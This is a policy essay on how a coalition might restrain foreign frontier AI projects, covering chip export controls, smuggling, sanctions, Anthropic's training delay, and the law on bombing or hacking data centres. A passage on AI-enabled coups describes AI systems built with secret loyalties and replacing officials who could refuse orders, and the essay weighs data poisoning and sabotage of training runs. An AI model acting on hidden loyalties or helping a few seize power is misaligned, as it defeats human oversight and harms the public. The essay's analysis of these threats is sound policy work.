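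An analysis that Anthropic cites forecasts that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By this measure China is falling further behind. But for a coalition that wants to keep outsiders below a dangerous level, the absolute amount of computing power matters more than the percentage. If Nvidia's output tripled between the two years, Huawei's would still grow by half.

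### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Even a small leak of chips can greatly change the balance. If Nvidia makes 100 units of computing power and Huawei makes four, the ratio is 25 to one. If five of Nvidia's units reach Chinese companies, it falls to about 11 to one.

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that sum would buy about 80,000 chips. The servers would have held fewer, because they contain other expensive parts, but this one alleged scheme may still have moved a large fraction of the number of chips it took to train GPT-6 Astra.

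Renting restricted American chips is easier than smuggling them. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on such chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. American law controls the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would change this, but the Senate had not passed it by May. thezvi reports that Amodei backs three other bills on chip exports.

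Rented chips are probably less of a problem for policing than smuggled ones. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can see how much compute a customer uses, and Washington can press the Malaysian government to cut the customer off. Nobody can do that with a smuggled chip in Inner Mongolia. Closing the rental route would slow Chinese developers, but it would also push them towards hardware that the coalition can neither see nor switch off. Anthropic wants to close both routes in order to widen the lead. A coalition that cared mainly about knowing what outsiders were training might prefer to leave some renting legal and demand records from the operators.

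### H200s and Chinese substitutes

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip much stronger than any it could legally export to China before. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that China will otherwise build its own chip industry and that it is better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

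Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the American chips on offer. In January 2026 news agencies reported that customs officials had told importers the H200 was not permitted, and that the government had told companies to buy it only when necessary. The government reportedly approved some purchases later that month. In 2025 it had warned companies against the weaker H20, citing security risks. But Chinese companies wanted American chips, and Anthropic quotes an executive at one of the largest as calling the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". The government seems to have accepted slower progress in AI to protect demand for domestic chips. Threatening to cut off supply gives the coalition less leverage over a country that refuses to buy its chips.

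Anthropic responds to the substitution argument by saying that China started its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that it still lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography and cannot make fast memory on a large scale. Both points are strong, but they don't fully answer the critics. Before 2022 most Chinese AI companies bought Nvidia's chips because they were better, and the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won by itself. The controls may therefore slow China for several years and leave it less dependent afterwards. That would suit a coalition that needed a lead only until about 2030, but not one that had to police China for decades.

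It is hard to tell how much the controls have achieved so far. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, and the gap has not obviously widened. Perhaps China would have caught up without the controls, or perhaps copying makes the number of chips less important than Anthropic believes. Chinese executives say that a shortage of compute holds them back, which supports the first explanation. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy, but the executives also have a motive, since they would like to buy more chips.

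### Counter-pressure

China controls a hub of its own, refining about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, missiles, hard drives and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks some Western car factories ran short of magnets and stopped work. In October 2025 it announced much wider rules that closely resembled the American ones. They would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths and singled out uses in advanced chips.

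Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones. The rest of the chip controls stayed in place. The United States therefore quickly gave up part of its economic pressure on an outsider that could retaliate.

Each side now has an incentive to replace what the other can withhold. Building refineries is simpler than building a chip industry, so the United States may end its dependence sooner. But refineries and magnet factories also take years to build, and the United States has to finish them before the next confrontation. Most outsiders have no hub of this kind and could not have forced such a truce.

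### How often economic pressure works

Chip controls are an unusual kind of sanction. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues studied some 200 sanctions episodes in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) and judged about a third at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the target had to make only a modest change and about 30% when the change was major. Giving up frontier AI would be a major change for China, though perhaps a modest one for a country that had only begun to buy chips.

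Robert Pape, who co-wrote the study of Britain's campaign against the slave trade, thought even a one-third success rate for sanctions was far too high. In a 1997 article he re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the same work had found among 115 episodes, and accepted only five. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Scholars still dispute his strict standard, under which a sanction gets no credit if the sanctioning state also used force. But a coalition considering economic pressure as an alternative to force should care about the cases he counted, in which sanctions worked without it.

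Two qualifications favour the coalition. Lists of sanctions, like lists of attacks on nuclear programmes, leave out threats that worked without being carried out. Chip controls also don't need China to give in, because they aim mainly to deny it technology and work to the extent that they delay it. The closest precedent is CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. It made Soviet purchases slower and more expensive. But in the 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba, in allied Japan, was caught having sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, which helped to undo part of the West's advantage.

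In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argues that states most often want to sanction their adversaries, but adversaries concede least, because they expect the other side to use any concession against them later. Friends concede more because they fear this less. South Korea and Taiwan gave way to American pressure over their nuclear programmes and North Korea did not, which fits his argument. By the same logic, the coalition's economic pressure would work best on states that depended on the coalition and trusted it, and worst on China.

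### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped most distillation of its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States has not acted, Chinese models are a few months behind, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI services and data centres around the world.

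Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months. One study it cites estimates that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI companies. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so Anthropic's range is roughly what an advantage in compute would bring if followers copied little. The measured gap of about seven months may be what remains of that advantage after copying. Better enforcement could reduce smuggling and distillation, but it wouldn't stop researchers from changing jobs or reading papers. The lower end of Anthropic's range is easier to believe, and it would still be close to the longest lead Epoch has recorded.

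Even then, Anthropic claims only that a larger lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade, not that the United States could make China stop. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower becomes less willing to pause as it falls further behind. So a lead that helped the United States bargain over trade could make China harder to persuade about safety.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this issue. Chinese companies undercut its prices, distillation copies a product it spent billions to develop, and fewer chips in China mean weaker competitors. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published a critique arguing that the company's safety narrative reinforces its market position. The critics have interests too, and Anthropic gives up sales by refusing to serve companies that are majority-owned from China. CAISI and AISI, which don't sell models, confirm that there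 is a gap. Prosecutors and journalists support much of what Anthropic says about smuggling and rented chips. The claim that the controls have been "incredibly successful" has the least support, because nobody knows how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

### Spending a lead on caution

Defenders of a lead often say it would allow more time to work on safety. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers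 from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead, and about half of a three-month lead, which is roughly what Anthropic might have over another American company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so losing six weeks now means losing about as much progress as the company made in 12 weeks then.

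Anthropic's delay has probably reduced the United States' lead over China by little or nothing, because OpenAI and Google can continue. A company that slows down alone can use only its own lead over its nearest competitor. Using the national lead would require all the leading American companies to slow down together, which is why Amodei wants a law. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next one, and wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. A laboratory that produced two such models a year would wait four to six months in total. The rule would use up a lead of six to 12 months in one to three years if China did not slow down and no other research could fill the waiting time. The actual loss would be smaller, because other research would continue.

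Amodei's critics disagree about whether this matters. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks the United States would be throwing away its advantage. thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Catching up is different from overtaking. A follower that relies on copying can keep advancing while the leader pauses, because it still has months of the leader's work to copy. Once it draws level, it has to invent the next step with less compute than the leader has. A pause might therefore erase most of a coalition's lead without giving China one of its own. That may be acceptable to a coalition that only wants to avoid defeat, but it would be disastrous for one that relied on its lead to police others.

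It is unclear how much Anthropic has given up. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for part of it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins. But Anthropic's stock market filing in October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement there would carry legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, though funds that track a major index also had to buy them that day.

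The independent evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could confirm when a training run started. But Beijing would have to trust evaluators let in by an American company whose chief executive wants to deny China chips.

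## Law and legitimacy: who would accept enforcement by a few

The coalition would need the trust of other governments besides Beijing. Every state with data centres, chips or researchers under the rule would ask what right a few others had to enforce it. These states could object that the enforcement was illegal or morally wrong, and if enough of them refused to accept it, it might also fail. An action can be legal, morally right or effective without being all three. Israel's strike on Syria in 2007 worked, although Syria had not attacked Israel and was not about to. Brazil protested in 1845 that Britain had no legal right to seize Brazilian slave ships, but few people now think Britain was wrong to do it.

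### When force is legal

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, quoted in *Cyber Warfare* (2019), bans "the threat or use of force" between states, so a coalition that deterred outsiders by threatening to bomb their data centres could break the law even if it never carried out the threat. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, list the exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*: a state may use force on another's territory with that state's consent, with UN Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

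The coalition could lawfully raid a small group in a friendly country if that country's government consented. The UN Security Council could authorise action against a weak state, but it will not authorise an attack on China, Russia, the United States, Britain or France, because each can veto its decisions. The coalition would have to claim self-defence to justify attacking any of those five.

The traditional test for an imminent attack dates from a quarrel between the United States and Britain in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that lasts for months leaves time to try other means. Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent attack on the United States. But they were writing about ordinary AI research, and a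 project on the brink of superintelligence would be a harder case.

The precedents are mixed. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, with the United States voting in favour, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It took no such step after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. In 2004 a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that a state worried about a threat that was not imminent should take its evidence to the Council instead of acting alone.

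Scher and colleagues try to solve the problem by treaty. In their draft, the parties agree that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them, and cite the UN Charter's right of self-defence. Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage or bomb it, even in a state that had not signed, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. This might work among the parties, since each has consented in advance, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined. The clause would therefore help a small coalition less than a large one, because more of its targets would be non-members.

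The coalition's rivals could also invoke a broad right of self-defence. Rehman and his colleagues at RAND call threats to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response. If they are right, a coalition that raced for a decisive lead to police others would be the aggressor, and China could claim self-defence if it attacked American data centres.

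### The unsettled law on cyber sabotage

The law on hacking is much less clear. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train an AI, would probably not count as a use of force. Many scholars say Stuxnet was a use of force because it damaged machines, but no state has said so officially.

Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think legality depends on the saboteur's aim, so quietly slowing a rival might be legal while trying to dictate its policy might not be. This is a problem for a coalition, because policing means making outsiders stop. The coalition would also have to announce its rules to deter outsiders, which would make the coercion easier to prove.

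States don't agree on whether merely entering a foreign network is illegal. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three positions. France and the African Union, which has 55 members, hold that any unauthorised access by a state breaches sovereignty. Japan and most Western governments see a breach only where there is physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

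Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the African Union's view, partly because more states now have AI systems worth protecting. If that view prevails, the coalition's spying would be illegal, as well as its sabotage. Under the British view, China could copy the weights of an American model without breaching American sovereignty. A coalition would find it hard to claim a right to hack outsiders while denying them the same right.

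The coalition could try to preserve the rule that protects its own laboratories by hacking in secret and denying it. Kurosaki cites the International Court of Justice, which reasoned in a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua that a state breaking a rule does not weaken it unless the state claims to be acting lawfully. Secrecy would therefore keep the rule intact, but it would do little to deter anyone.

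| Action against an outsider that has not consented | Main legal obstacle | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell it chips | Few, apart from trade agreements | Fairly clear: the court in the Nicaragua case did not treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention |
| Copying its files | Sovereignty | Disputed |
| Corrupting its training data | Sovereignty and non-intervention | Disputed |
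| Destroying its chips by hacking | The ban on force | Probably illegal, but largely untested |
| Bombing its data centre | The ban on force | Illegal without self-defence or the Security Council's approval |

The actions that would stop a project most quickly are at the bottom of the table, where the law is least favourable.

If enforcement became a war, the laws of war would apply too. They allow attacks only on objects that contribute to military action, so a civilian training run would not become a lawful target merely because it was dangerous. Many data centres also serve people who have nothing to do with AI. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that some banks in the United Arab Emirates had outages after attacks on Amazon's data centres there. In 2021 an accidental fire at one French site took down more than 3.6 million web pages. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament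 research institute (UNIDIR), notes that data centre staff lose their protection as civilians if they take a direct part in hostilities, but leaves open whether running a data centre that also serves an army would count.

### Whether it could be right anyway

The moral case for overriding an outsider's consent is that anyone who builds something that might kill everybody imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Police don't need a suspect's consent to enter a flat where he is making a bomb, and a government has no better claim than the suspect to decide alone about a danger to the whole world.

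This argument is strong if the danger is real and large, but simple arithmetic can make it justify an attack on almost any project. If a project has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, stopping it saves 80 million lives on average. If the chance is one in a million, stopping it still saves 8,000, more than an air raid on one building would probably kill. Nobody can measure a risk that small, so anyone who wanted to attack could claim it exists.

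Estimates of the risk also differ widely. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing the human race by the end of the decade above 10%. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump calling the technology "almost completely good". The US government, which would lead the most plausible coalition, does not currently accept that AI is dangerous enough to justify policing.

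Outsiders can reply that they would bear the harms of enforcement without having a say in it. Their hospitals and companies might lose AI services, their economies might grow more slowly, and some of their citizens might die in an attack based on a mistake, yet they could not vote the coalition's leaders out of office. The coalition would also have a conflict of interest, since its companies would profit when foreign laboratories closed. This objection is very strong against a coalition that keeps building what it forbids others to build, but weaker against one that stops its own development, as Britain gave up its own slave trade, because that coalition bears the same losses.

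The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to meet both concerns in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), written after the invasion of Iraq. They think preventive force can be justified when it protects the basic human rights of people everywhere, but they don't trust any state to decide this alone. A state that wanted to attack would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council, or to a coalition of democracies if the Council was deadlocked. Afterwards an impartial commission would check whether the threat had existed. If there had been no threat, the attacker would compensate the victim, and otherwise the states that had opposed the attack would share its costs.

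Having to pay compensation for wrong attacks would make the coalition less willing to bomb. In the earlier example of a suspected site in a weak state, bombing was worthwhile if there was at least an 8% chance that the site was guilty. If the coalition also had to pay 20, in the units of that example, for each wrong attack, the threshold would rise to about 31%.

The scheme fits AI less well than it fits nuclear weapons. Bombs might destroy the records of what the chips were doing, and even if the commission found a forbidden model, it could not easily tell whether the model would have been dangerous. No one could make a dominant coalition pay compensation, either. Iraq never received redress for Osirak. The coalition could put the money into escrow beforehand, along the lines Patell and Guest discuss. But Buchanan and Keohane's second route relies on a vote among democracies, which China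 would probably not regard as impartial.

### Who would restrain the enforcer

Even a coalition that began with good intentions could later abuse its power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who seize power illegally have always needed many people to obey them, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. If AI can do their work, this check disappears. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later uses. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

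A policing coalition's lead would be almost the same thing as this kind of exclusive access. The coalition would also need very large-scale surveillance, which it could turn on its own citizens. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. They add that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable internally.

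Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts audit the systems for secret loyalties, and that several parts of government have access to the strongest ones. These measures are sensible, but each lets more people learn what the systems can do, which makes covert tools harder to keep secret. A secret court is one possible compromise. The United States has had one since 1978 to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents, and the court granted more than 99% of the government's requests in its first three decades. Its defenders say that officials withdrew or rewrote weak requests before the judges ruled, but the record still suggests that judges who hear only one side rarely refuse.

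Coalition members could restrain each other if every attack needed unanimous approval. This would slow the coalition down, and it would only work if members other than the United States could check the evidence themselves instead of relying on Washington's summary. The safeguards would also have to survive changes of government. In 15 years of policing, the United States would hold at least three presidential elections, and outsiders would be subject to the decisions of whoever won.

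### Whether it would fail without acceptance

Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) gives three reasons why states obey a rule: they fear punishment, they gain from obeying, or they think the rule is legitimate. A coalition that relied only on fear would have to watch everybody.

Governments that accept a rule do much of the searching themselves. In the earlier example, the coalition had to watch 5,000 suspicious sites and got about 100 false alarms. If it could rely on other governments to clear 4,500 of those sites, it would have 500 left and about 10 false alarms. Governments that reject the rule might help their companies hide, much as Iran has kept inspectors away from the sites that Israel and the United States bombed.

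States may also try to depend less on the enforcer. Kurosaki cites a count, as of January 2026, of nearly 130 national projects in more than 50 countries to build AI that foreigners don't control. Many of these projects probably have more to do with jobs and national pride than with fear of the United States, but a coalition that attacked foreign data centres would give all of those countries another reason to pursue them. In 2005 Robert Pape argued that American preventive war was provoking "soft balancing", his term for resistance by economic and diplomatic means. His critics answered that most of his examples were ordinary bargaining.

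Allies can refuse to help. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, although Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid. The invasion went ahead from Kuwait and overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks. An ally's refusal would matter more in AI, because chip controls depend on Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms that the coalition can't easily replace.

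Voters at home may also tire of enforcement. In March 2003, about seven in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that using force in Iraq was the right decision. Five years later, fewer than four in ten said so. The war turned out to rest on false claims about weapons, and thousands of Americans died in it. Accurate, inexpensive enforcement with few casualties might keep its support for longer, but voters would never see the disasters it had prevented.

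But strong powers often get their way without consent. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, most of which had no vote in it. Foreign banks treated them as risky, and by 2006 all of them had changed their laws enough to get off the list. To test how well the rules worked, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, as they report in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which suggests that the pressure had worked on the weaker countries and that the countries enforcing the rules were less strict themselves.

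But giving up frontier AI is a much bigger concession than checking customers' passports. Iran and North Korea are still on the blacklist and have not given in. Pressure without consent therefore seems to work for modest demands on states that need the enforcer's banks or chips, which is roughly consistent with the record of sanctions.

Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the Task Force's risk group, applies a similar idea to AI in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman argues that an agreement can work without trust if cheating is "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or a sudden jump in a developer's use of chips. When the signs appeared, developers would slow down or pause specified work. But her plan relies on both powers agreeing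 to the rule, so it offers little guidance on how a coalition could enforce rules without consent.

### What governments asked for in 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain thresholds. They also wanted AI to comply with international law, and did not want the response to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. By late October, more than 30 political leaders had backed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge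 and Robert Orr.

The leaders did not ask anyone to use force or sanctions, or even to slow AI down. Signing also required little of them, since hardly any of their countries has a leading laboratory to restrain. But the first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands (where ASML is based), whose help an American coalition would want. They all asked for an institution open to every country. LaForge and Orr suggest that such middle powers could make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. This would be a kind of policing by outsiders, aimed mainly at the American and Chinese companies that lead the field.

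Neither the United States nor China signed. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to Aguirre's *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute (2026). China's foreign ministry publicly took nearly the opposite view. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that the ministry wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and is willing to keep talking to Washington. Beijing gives up little by taking this position while Washington blocks such a scheme, but the position gives China an easy argument against enforcement by a few.

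The United States and China have mostly dealt with each other directly. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would hold a first "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

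After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in every major military decision that uses AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

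By early December the dialogue had produced a warning channel, a plan to share testing methods and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Neither government had publicly agreed to limit its AI development or to admit inspectors. Meanwhile, American pressure continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States was not seeking the "strangulation of China" and was not forcing Asian countries to choose between the two powers. He spoke days before a fourth meeting between Trump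 and Xi and had good reason to sound reassuring. But a coalition that meant to police China would have to force that choice on China's neighbours, particularly those that make chips.

### What the public wants

Surveys show broad support for international rules. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), and about three-quarters thought AI needed international laws. Gallup found in the same year that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. Asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of friendly countries and 14% working alone.

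The surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, so support may have grown since. But people can favour rules without wanting their government to attack the countries that break them. In a CNN poll taken just after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, 56% of Americans disapproved of the strikes, although no American had died in the operation.
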